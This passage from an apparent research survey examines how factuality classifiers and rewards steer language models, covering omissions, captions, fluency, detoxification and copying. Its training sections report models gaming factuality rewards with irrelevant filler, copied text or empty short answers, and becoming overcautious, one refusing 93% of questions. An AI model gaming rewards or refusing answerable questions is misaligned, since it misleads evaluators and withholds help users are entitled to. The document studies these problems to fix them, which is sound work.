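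Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues (2025), in *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others*, tested this kind of omission. GPT-4o answered 6,733 questions in a paragraph each. It then made two altered copies of every answer, one without the most important information and one with that information falsified. For a question about Geronimo's tribe, the first copy drops the sentence that identifies him as Apache but keeps true remarks about his leadership. For questions with a single answer, the averages were:

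| Measure | Original | Key fact missing | Key fact wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision of vital claims | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Recall of vital facts | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

A reranker that used FActScore would not, on average, rank an answer that addresses the question above one that doesn't. Counting only the claims that GPT-4o labelled as vital makes falsehoods much easier to detect, but it doesn't help with omissions. Only the recall measure does, and it needs a list of the facts that a good answer should contain. Wanner and colleagues drew that list from source documents. This is feasible when the guide classifier has a source, but for an open-ended biography it is unclear which facts are vital. The copies without the key fact also contained about a quarter fewer claims than the originals, so the loss of less important facts may explain part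 of their drop in recall.

### What guidance does to image captions

The clearest decode-time evidence on this trade-off comes from image descriptions, where missing objects are easy to count. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* uses two guides. One is a trained model that gives low scores to captions with invented objects. The other runs an object detector on the image and computes what share of the detected objects the caption mentions. The program samples 30 candidates for each next sentence and keeps the one with the highest value of

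w · (precision score) + (1 − w) · (recall score)

At w = 1, only the precision guide counts. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, on two sets of images:

| Setting | Named objects that are absent, COCO | Real objects named, COCO | Caption length, COCO | Real objects named, AMBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 15.1% | 81.3% | 90.1 | 49.3% |
| w = 1 | 4.5% | 76.0% | 95.9 | 52.4% |
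| w = 0.5 | 5.3% | 78.6% | 98.0 | 60.8% |
| w = 0.25 | 7.7% | 81.6% | 105.3 | 63.8% |
| w = 0 | 24.2% | 85.2% | 108.9 | 64.3% |

On COCO, guiding for precision alone cut invented objects as a share of all mentions by 70% and lowered recall by about five points. The captions became slightly longer, so their length would not have revealed the loss. With w = 0.25, the share of invented objects was half that of unguided captions, and recall was no lower. Changing w trades precision against recall, but guided captions are better than unguided ones over much of its range. On AMBER, even guiding for precision alone slightly raised the share of real objects named.

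Two newer models started with fewer errors and had less room to improve. At w = 1, the rate of invented objects on COCO fell from 5.8% to 4.4% for Llama-3.2-Vision and from 6.1% to 4.3% for SmolVLM-2. Both lost about two points of recall, and their captions became 5% and 8% shorter, respectively.

In one published example, guidance corrected one part of an image caption but made another part vaguer. The image shows an otter and two frisbees. The unguided caption names the frisbees but calls the otter a brown bear. At w = 0.5, the animal is "possibly a beaver", which the paper counts as a misidentification despite the hedge. At w = 1, the caption names the otter, but the frisbees become "two circular objects". A single selected example can't show how often this happens, but it resembles the invented case in which a high λ replaced an architect's name with "an experienced architect".

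Other decode-time results are mixed. Yang and colleagues' rollback method reduced Qwen2-VL's coverage of real objects by nearly a fifth. But human raters found the summaries from Wan and colleagues' lookahead more informative, and Ri and colleagues' reranker mostly added supported points. Neither the lookahead nor the reranker measured the precision of separate claims, which may be why the answers didn't shrink.

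### Training towards a factuality score

Most of the evidence on text comes from studies that train the language model on a factuality score. These studies show what the scores reward under strong optimization, but they probably overstate what a reranker with a few candidates would do, because training can shift a model much further than selection can. Choosing the best of N answers can make any type of answer at most N times as common, a limit that doesn't apply to training. For example, a habit that appears in 2% of samples can appear in at most 18% of the answers chosen from pools of ten.

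Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a reward that has up to three parts. The first is S/(T + 1), which is precision with one added to the denominator. The second grows with the logarithm of the number of supported claims, to encourage detail. The third is a bonus if a language model prefers the answer to a reference answer, which is meant to keep answers relevant. VeriScore, a pipeline that splits an answer into verifiable claims and checks them against web search results, supplied S and T. GPT-4o then compared each trained model's answers with the original model's:

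| Reward | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

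The model trained for precision alone gave answers with more supported claims than before, but GPT-4o judged them worse. The extra one in the score's denominator may explain part of the increase in claims. An answer with one true claim scores 0.50, one with three scores 0.75, and one with 30 scores 0.97, so a model that can find safe facts raises its score by adding more of them.

Many of the added facts had little to do with the question. In an early experiment, the model answered "Who is Leon Wildes?" by calling him an immigration attorney, saying that details were not readily available, and then listing correct facts about immigration law. Rewarding detail as well as precision improved both precision and the number of true claims, enough to make this the best model in the table on those two measures alone, but it lowered the win rate.

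Adding the relevance term restored the win rate to 54.4% but lowered precision by 1.6 points. This is strong evidence that the precision reward was missing something, but it's less clear that relevance was the only thing missing. The win rate measures GPT-4o's general preference between two answers, and no human raters checked it.

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, found similar behaviour in Qwen3-8B. Training with VeriScore as the reward lowered the model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, from 54.7 to 42.2. They report that the model learned to add irrelevant true information and to replace detail with broad, trivially true statements.

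Their alternative is a binary reward. A language model compares the whole answer with retrieved documents and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. Training with this reward left the AlpacaEval score almost unchanged, at 53.9. In biographies, the average number of claims fell from 30.0 to 13.6. Incorrect claims fell from 21.2 to 5.0, while correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. A sharp drop in length therefore isn't evidence of evasion by itself.

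It is slightly surprising that this reward works so well, because an answer that says nothing can't contradict a document and so gets the full reward. A separate penalty for moving away from its original behaviour kept the model from exploiting this. Chen, Asai and colleagues found that when the penalty was weak, the model earned the reward with short, uninformative answers. Tripling the penalty prevented this. In weighted decoding, the language model's own probabilities have a similar effect because they lower the scores of unusually short answers, but reranking ignores these probabilities.

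### Five methods on one benchmark

*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* retrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five published methods and tested them all in the same way. The only clear improvements over the original model were one small gain in F1@K and an artefact of FAITH's short answers. FAITH cut the average biography from 274 words to three, and the average number of supported claims from 12.0 to 0.4, but it had the highest precision, 37.4% against 35.1%.

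The paper also scored every method's answers with every method's reward, and the rewards ranked the answers differently. FLAME's reward scored the original model's answers above those of the model trained with FLAME, while the rewards of two other methods, KnowRL and FAITH, scored FLAME's answers higher. None of the benchmarks gave that ranking. FactGRPO's reward scored its own model's answers higher only because all the others failed its format check. Similarly, Wan and colleagues found that the best summary by one metric is often unremarkable by another. The label "factuality" on a guide classifier's score is therefore little help in predicting which answers it will select.

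An answer padded with filler can still score high on precision. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a model trained with FactGRPO, the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, wrote that it had no information about him and then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. This answer scored 0.93 on the precision part of the reward. For the models that wrote long answers, using a language model to filter out irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 points on general instructions.

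However, the comparison doesn't show that training caused the filler. The original model's biographies contained about 1.4 supported but irrelevant claims each, and the FactGRPO model's about 1.1. On general instructions, the original model averaged 4.0 and the FactGRPO model 4.4. The FactGRPO run also used only about a tenth of the published training, so a fully trained model might pad more. The filter was also too strict. When two annotators agreed on a label, they confirmed only 55% of the claims the filter had marked irrelevant.

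For steering, the filler in the original model's answers matters more than the small differences between methods, because a decoder can select only what the model already tends to write. Claim checkers may also favour filler, since general facts are easier to confirm than obscure ones. In the same audit, the annotators agreed with 97% of VeriScore's acceptances but only 65% of its rejections. Many of the rejected claims had support. If a checker rejects a true detail about Diego Suarez and accepts a platitude about gardening, a decoder that follows it will tend to favour the platitude.

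### When caution is the right answer

Some of this sparseness is desirable. When a model can't reliably give a person's birth year, admitting that is more truthful than guessing, so the admission should score higher.

A model that becomes less cautious can give many more wrong answers, as happened with the FactGRPO model. On 1,000 difficult questions with short answers, the original model declined 812, answered 34 correctly and got 154 wrong. After training, it declined only 414, answered 52 correctly (18 more) and got 534 wrong (380 more).

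How cautious a model should be depends on how harmful an error is. If a right answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −k, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above k/(1 + k). That threshold is 50% if the penalty for an error equals the reward for a right answer, and 80% if the penalty is four times the reward. KnowRL's reward gives 2 for a right answer, 1 for a refusal and −1 for an error, which favours refusing whenever the chance of being right is below two-thirds.

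The difference between calibrated caution and evasion is whether the caution falls on the claims that would have been wrong. Counting refusals can't show this, but counting the right answers that survive can. Two trained models make a useful comparison:

| Model and test | Refusals | Correct answers | Correct answers expected if the extra refusals were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the binary reward, PopQA | 8% → 55% | 20.4% → 18.0% | 10.0% |
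| KnowRL's released model, SimpleQA | 10% → 93% | 9 → 2 of 500 | 0.7 of 500 |

Most of the answers that the model stopped giving after training with the binary reward were wrong, and its wrong answers fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. When Chen, Asai and colleagues required it to answer every question, its accuracy was 20.6%, compared with 20.2% before training, so training had not reduced its knowledge. KnowRL's published accuracy also rose, and *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* reproduced the rise, from 2.0% to 5.7%. But that measure excludes refusals, and the 5.7% is two correct answers out of 35, which is too few to show that the model refused the right questions.

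Reranking could have a similar effect. If each candidate had a 10% chance of being a refusal, a guide that always preferred refusals would pick a refusal 65% of the time with ten candidates and 94% of the time with 26.

In long answers, a model needs to be cautious about individual claims rather than the whole question. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to list its claims and give each a confidence between 0 and 1. The system drops claims whose confidence is below a chosen threshold, writes the answer from the rest, and shows the reader the confidence next to each claim.

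Whether this is calibrated caution depends on how well the confidence scores separate true claims from false ones. A common measure, expected calibration error, compares average confidence with the share of claims that are true, but it can mislead here. If 80% of a model's claims are true and it gives every claim a confidence of 0.8, its calibration error is zero, but the scores are useless for deciding which claims to drop. Liu and Wang therefore emphasise AUROC, the probability that a random true claim gets a higher confidence than a random false one, which is 0.5 for this model.

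Liu and Wang's method raised AUROC from 0.541 to 0.667 on FactBench, a set of varied factual prompts. On biographies, it scored 0.676, slightly below the 0.691 from the original model's token probabilities. Both of the method's scores are well above chance but still imply many mistakes, so a strict threshold will remove many true claims. Liu and Wang plot accuracy against recall for a range of thresholds, showing how much content is lost for each gain in accuracy.

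Training accuracy and confidence together left about 95% of the confidence scores above 0.9. Training the two in separate stages avoided this. In the accuracy stage, the reward is a sum rather than a ratio. Each true claim adds 1 − ε and each false claim subtracts ε, if the answer passes checks for relevance and format. Including a claim therefore raises the expected reward if its chance of being true is above ε, regardless of how accurate the rest of the answer is.

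A reranker could use the same sum. With ε = 0.5, the biography with seven true claims out of ten scores 2.0 and the one with three safe claims scores 1.5, so the reranker would choose the more informative one. With ε = 0.6, the value Liu and Wang used in their main experiments, the scores are 1.0 and 1.2, so it would choose the safe one. At the same setting, a biography with the seven true claims and no errors would score 2.8. At ε = 1, a true claim adds nothing to the score, so there is no reason to say anything. Liu and Wang's model became too conservative at that setting, and its recall fell.

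## Fluency, copying and variety

A guided answer can be accurate and complete and still read badly. When a guide classifier changes the next token, it picks one to which the language model gave a lower probability. Suppose a model is about to write "The tower was designed by Jones", and the classifier gives every proposed name a low score. The program might write "designed by many" instead, and the model must then continue a phrase it would seldom have produced. Its training data contained few similar passages, so its next predictions are likely to be less reliable. They may also be spread more evenly over the vocabulary, which gives the classifier more influence over the following token.

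The usual automatic measure of fluency is perplexity, which shows how predictable a text is to a language model, normally a different one from the model that wrote it:

perplexity = exp( −(1/T) Σₜ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x) )

A perplexity of 25 means that the evaluating model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 25 equally likely tokens. Lower values are supposed to indicate more fluent text.

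With the 99-to-1 preference from the earlier example, greedy weighted decoding can replace a token with one that is at most 99^λ times less probable. If this happens once every 20 tokens and the same model measures perplexity, the replacements alone raise perplexity by at most 6% at λ = 0.25, 26% at λ = 1 and 99% at λ = 3. These figures exclude the effect on later tokens.

### What the early methods cost

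The best-known measurements come from 2019 to 2021, when researchers steered versions of GPT-2 towards a topic, a sentiment, a verse form or inoffensive language. Each row compares unguided with guided text:

| Method and task | Success | Perplexity | Human rating of fluency or quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient guidance, topic | 11.1% → 46.9% on topic | 39.9 → 43.6 | 3.60 → 3.39 out of 5 |
| Gradient guidance, sentiment | 19.3% → 39.6% correct | 42.1 → 41.8 | 3.54 → 2.79 out of 5 |
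| *GeDi*, toxicity | 1.45 → 1.17 on a scale from 1 to 3 | – | 3.23 → 3.44 out of 4 |
| *DExperts*, toxicity | 52.0% → 12.8% of prompts give toxic text at least once in 25 tries | 25.5 → 32.4 | About equal |
| *FUDGE*, couplets | 0% → 44% correct | 44.3 → 70.9 | – |

Perplexities are not comparable between these papers because they used different evaluating models. Average perplexity also doesn't show how unevenly the damage is spread across outputs. When Liu and colleagues used gradient guidance to control sentiment, average perplexity was 142 for positive text and 182 for negative text, compared with 29 for unguided GPT-2. They attribute the high averages to occasional outputs with extremely high perplexity.

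Liu and colleagues also measured the trade-off by varying the guidance strength. Stronger guidance steadily increased control over sentiment, but it also increased perplexity. They chose a strength of 3.2 because, beyond about that point, each further gain in sentiment control brought a larger loss of fluency. At that strength, the share of positive continuations of neutral prompts rose from 50% to 94%, and perplexity rose from 29 to 46.

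### What perplexity misses

In the sentiment test by Dathathri and colleagues, guidance lowered the human fluency rating by 0.75 points but left perplexity almost unchanged. Repetition is a likely reason, because the guided passages contained a smaller share of distinct words and word pairs. In *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022) found that repeated passages lower perplexity without improving the text, that short texts tend to score worse than long ones, and that punctuation can change the score considerably.

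Dathathri and colleagues then generated several guided passages per prompt, discarded the repetitive ones and kept the one with the best classifier score. The human rating recovered from 2.79 to 3.29, but perplexity worsened from 41.8 to 46.6.

Good writing can have a high perplexity because it is unusual. On the couplet task, Shakespeare's lines had a perplexity of 334, far higher than any machine-written lines. *FUDGE* attributes this to the evaluation models being designed for more modern English. In *LingGen* (2024), the method with the highest human fluency rating had a slightly higher perplexity than some of its competitors.

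*Language Detoxification with Attribute-Discriminative Latent Space* (2022) reports a larger discrepancy. Its method had 109% higher perplexity than *DExperts*, yet people rated its fluency as comparable or better. The paper attributes the extra perplexity mostly to incoherent continuations of toxic prompts, which is odd because incoherence ought to be a real loss of quality.

Another drawback of perplexity is that correcting a common mistake often raises it, because the correct word is less probable. In the hypothetical Edison example, changing the telephone's inventor from Edison to Bell lowers the sentence's probability from 0.6 to 0.4 and so raises its perplexity, although both sentences read equally well.

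### When guidance costs little

People sometimes rate guided text as highly as unguided text, or higher. Krause and colleagues found that *GeDi* made GPT-2 less toxic and slightly improved its linguistic quality. When they steered towards four news topics, quality fell by 0.05 points on three of them and by 0.23 on the fourth. Raters found *DExperts* as fluent as GPT-2 when it reduced toxicity, and more fluent when it steered negative prompts towards positive continuations.

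These comparisons may overstate how much classifier guidance helps, because GPT-2's poor writing left more room for improvement than a current model's does.

Reranking finished outputs is the safest option for fluency, since the language model writes every candidate without interference. In the sentiment test, reranking unguided passages raised accuracy from 19.3% to 41.5%, slightly more than gradient guidance did, and the fluency rating rose from 3.54 to 3.65. Reranking worked much less well for topics, where it raised the share of on-topic passages from only 11.1% to 15.8%. It is therefore a good choice when the model already produces the desired kind of text fairly often.

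Weighted decoding should also do little harm to the text when the guidance is weak and the program considers only tokens to which the language model already assigns a fairly high probability. The evidence from factuality steering is weaker, because Lango and Dušek's annotators hardly agreed on which outputs were disfluent, and the automatic and human scores for Choi and colleagues' tree search moved in opposite directions.

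### Lessons from detoxification

Reducing toxic language is the best-studied parallel to steering for factuality. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested whether better classifier scores matched human judgment. They used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters and three ways of making it less toxic:

- removing toxic documents from the training data;
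- generating up to four continuations and returning the first with a toxicity score below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none passed;
- gradient guidance with a toxicity classifier.

A separate classifier, Perspective, then estimated how often the model produced toxic text at least once in 25 attempts:

| Method | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 87% |
| Gradient guidance | 25% | 76% |
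| Selection from four | 5% | 31% |
| All three, with the strictest training filter | 1% | 8% |

Perspective was not fully independent in the last row because it had also filtered the training data.

For the human evaluation, Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each of 300 continuations per setting. They deliberately included many with high Perspective scores and corrected the averages for this. The methods did reduce toxicity, since human ratings of it fell largely in step with the classifier's.

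The classifier was much less reliable on the high-scoring text that remained after strong steering. People judged most continuations with a Perspective score above 0.75 to be harmless, including a description of a Belgian-style ale that scored 0.90. The strictest combination left only three continuations in this range, so the evidence for it is limited.

Much of this decline would happen even if the classifier's error rates stayed the same. Suppose it flags 80% of toxic texts and 1% of harmless ones. If 10% of texts are toxic, about 90% of its flags are correct, but if steering reduces the toxic share to 0.5%, only about 29% are. At that point, lowering the score further mostly removes harmless text.

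Factuality classifiers have the same problem. Once steering has removed most false claims, many of the claims that the classifier still rejects may be true, and stronger guidance would remove those too. For factuality, accepting a false claim is the more dangerous mistake, and the analysis of high-scoring text doesn't measure it. This mistake is also harder to check for, because raters need evidence to recognise a wrong date but can usually recognise an insult by reading it.

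A classifier's biases can also determine which subjects disappear from the generated text. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's flagged continuations and 30.2% of those from the model trained on the most heavily filtered data. If a factuality classifier wrongly rejects true claims about obscure people, steering will similarly make the model write less about them.

Ordinary measures of text quality may not reveal such a loss. Welbl and colleagues found that steering changed human ratings of grammar, comprehensibility and consistency by at most 4%, although they had removed the most repetitive outputs of gradient guidance beforehand. They also proved that a filter can suppress a subject almost completely without much effect on how well the model predicts existing documents. If the filter accepts every text with a probability of at least ε, the average loss per token on a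 document of n tokens rises by at most

−(ln ε)/n

The filter can reduce a document's probability by at most a factor of ε, and perplexity spreads this single reduction over all n tokens. Even if the filter accepts texts on a subject only once in 100 million attempts, the perplexity of a 500-token document on that subject rises by less than 4%.

### Copying as a way to be grounded

Extractive text reuses the source's words, while abstractive text rephrases them. Copying is the easiest way to stay grounded in the source, and Wan and colleagues' lookahead summaries became less abstractive as they became more factual. Accepting copied sentences is correct, but they give little evidence that the model can restate the source accurately in its own words.

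Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, measured copied and authored sentences separately. They counted a sentence as copied if at least half of its words were in sequences of five or more words that also appeared in the source passages, and as authored otherwise.

Four models from the Qwen and Llama families answered questions from four datasets. On average, a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck classified authored sentences as unsupported 2.3 to 4.4 times as often as copied ones, depending on the dataset. Human annotators found a larger gap on one dataset, where they labeled 12.2% of authored sentences and 1.9% of copied ones as unsupported.

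The groundedness score, the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support, therefore depends on how much the model copies:

score = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

Here s_a and s_c are the support rates of authored and copied sentences, and ρ is the share of sentences that are copied. With the human-labelled rates, an answer without copying scores 87.8% on average and an entirely copied one scores 98.1%. A model can therefore gain about ten points by copying, without making its own sentences more reliable.

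Pham and colleagues then trained models with this score as the reward. These are the results for Qwen3.5-9B on ASQA, a set of questions that need long answers. Empty sentences are those that the checker accepts from the question alone, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song:

| Reward | Groundedness score | Words copied | Length in words | Empty sentences | Refusals | Contains the expected answers |
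|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 87.1% | 38.8% | 73.5 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Score alone | 98.9% | 72.8% | 13.7 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Score, with a penalty for moving away from the original model | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60.0 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| Score, with a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 11.8% | 36.9 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Guided by the score alone, the model wrote very short answers that were mostly copied text. A penalty stopped the copying, but the model then declined to answer most questions.

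Their remedy, Authored-Sentence Credit, rewards a sentence only if it is authored, supported by the passages and not empty. It also compares each sentence with all the others sampled for the same question, so a copied sentence gets no credit for appearing in a good answer.

Discounting copied sentences in this way slightly reduced the gain in the ordinary groundedness score. Averaged over four models and five datasets, the score rose from 83.5% to 90.6%, compared with 92.7% for the ordinary reward with a penalty for moving away from the original model. But the sentences the models wrote themselves improved more. As scored by a judge not used in training, the share of these sentences without support fell by a median of 38%, and the number with support per answer rose by 46%. With the ordinary reward and penalty, the number with support fell for three of the four models.

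Human annotators confirmed the improvement in groundedness for Llama-3.1-8B, where the share of unsupported sentences fell from 33.2% to 24.8%. Their overall preferences were less clear, as they favored the new answers in 22 of 75 pairs and the original model's in 12. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 12% of the time. The method also has a loophole, because it counts a close paraphrase as authored rather than copied.

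All of these methods train the language model, so their results probably overstate how much copying decode-time steering would cause. However, Pham and colleagues also compared eight sampled answers per question from each model before this training. For every model and dataset, answers that copied more tended to score higher, so a reranker using the same score would tend to choose them. The reranker could instead count supported sentences that the model wrote itself, though Pham and colleagues did not test this. Copying is an advantage when readers want exact quotations, such as the wording of a contract.

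### Keeping variety where it is harmless

Making sampling less random is a simple way to reduce errors, but it also makes the answers more alike, which lowers the coverage of a reranker's pool.

*REAL Sampling* (Chang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reduces randomness only where it predicts a hallucination. Many words could begin a new sentence, but only a few names can correctly follow "The film was written by". A language model may be equally uncertain in both places, so its uncertainty doesn't distinguish them.

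Their method compares models of different sizes from the same family. Larger models tend to be more certain about the next token, especially where there are few correct answers. A small model with 70 million parameters learns this trend and estimates how uncertain an infinitely large model would be. The amount by which the actual model's predicted uncertainty exceeds this estimate is the residual entropy, which sets the threshold for top-p sampling:

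p = exp(−residual entropy / T)

T controls the overall randomness. At T = 2, a residual entropy of 0 gives a p of 1, so the program can choose any token. A residual entropy of 3 gives a p of 0.22, which restricts it to the few most probable tokens.

On a benchmark with 16,000 prompts, the method produced more factual text from the 6.9-billion-parameter model Pythia than ordinary top-p sampling did at the same level of diversity. It increased decoding time by only 11%.

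The human evaluation was less conclusive. Raters judged the new method's text more factual than that of top-p sampling in 26% of comparisons and less factual in 20.5%, but the difference was not significant. The advantage became significant, at 35.5% to 21.5%, when Chang and colleagues added contrastive decoding, which favours tokens that the large model gives a higher probability than a small one does. Raters also slightly preferred the new method's fluency, with or without this addition. In a story-writing test, GPT-3.5 chose the method's stories over those from top-p sampling 52.6% of the time, so the method doesn't seem to have made the stories worse.

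This method has no external check on truth. If models of every size assign high probability to the same misconception, the residual entropy is low and the method does not correct the error. An external classifier could in principle detect it.

Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025), in *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, tested three other ways of reducing hallucination on programming problems and stories. Chain of Verification has the model draft an answer, ask and answer questions about it, and revise it. DoLa subtracts an early layer's predictions from a later layer's. Retrieval, which they tested only on programming, gives the model relevant documents.

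Variety here means the share of programming techniques that did not appear in human solutions or, for stories, the share of distinct word sequences. Chain of Verification increased variety for most models, by up to 12.5% in programming and by about 2–8% in stories. DoLa reduced it, usually by 1–3% but by about 8% in the smallest model's stories. The models' ability to solve problems within the given constraints hardly changed.

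In Banerjee and colleagues' experiments, retrieval lowered variety by as much as 5% for one model, while DoLa lowered it by only 0.5–1% for three of the five models in the programming test. These results don't clearly support their conclusion that DoLa suppresses variety and retrieval has no effect. The programming measure also counts unusual techniques in programs that don't work, so a higher value doesn't always mean more useful ideas.

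None of the three methods uses an external factuality classifier, and such a classifier could affect stories quite differently. Almost every sentence about an invented character is literally false, so the classifier could penalise the whole story. A program would need to switch the guidance off for fiction, or apply it only to claims meant to be true.
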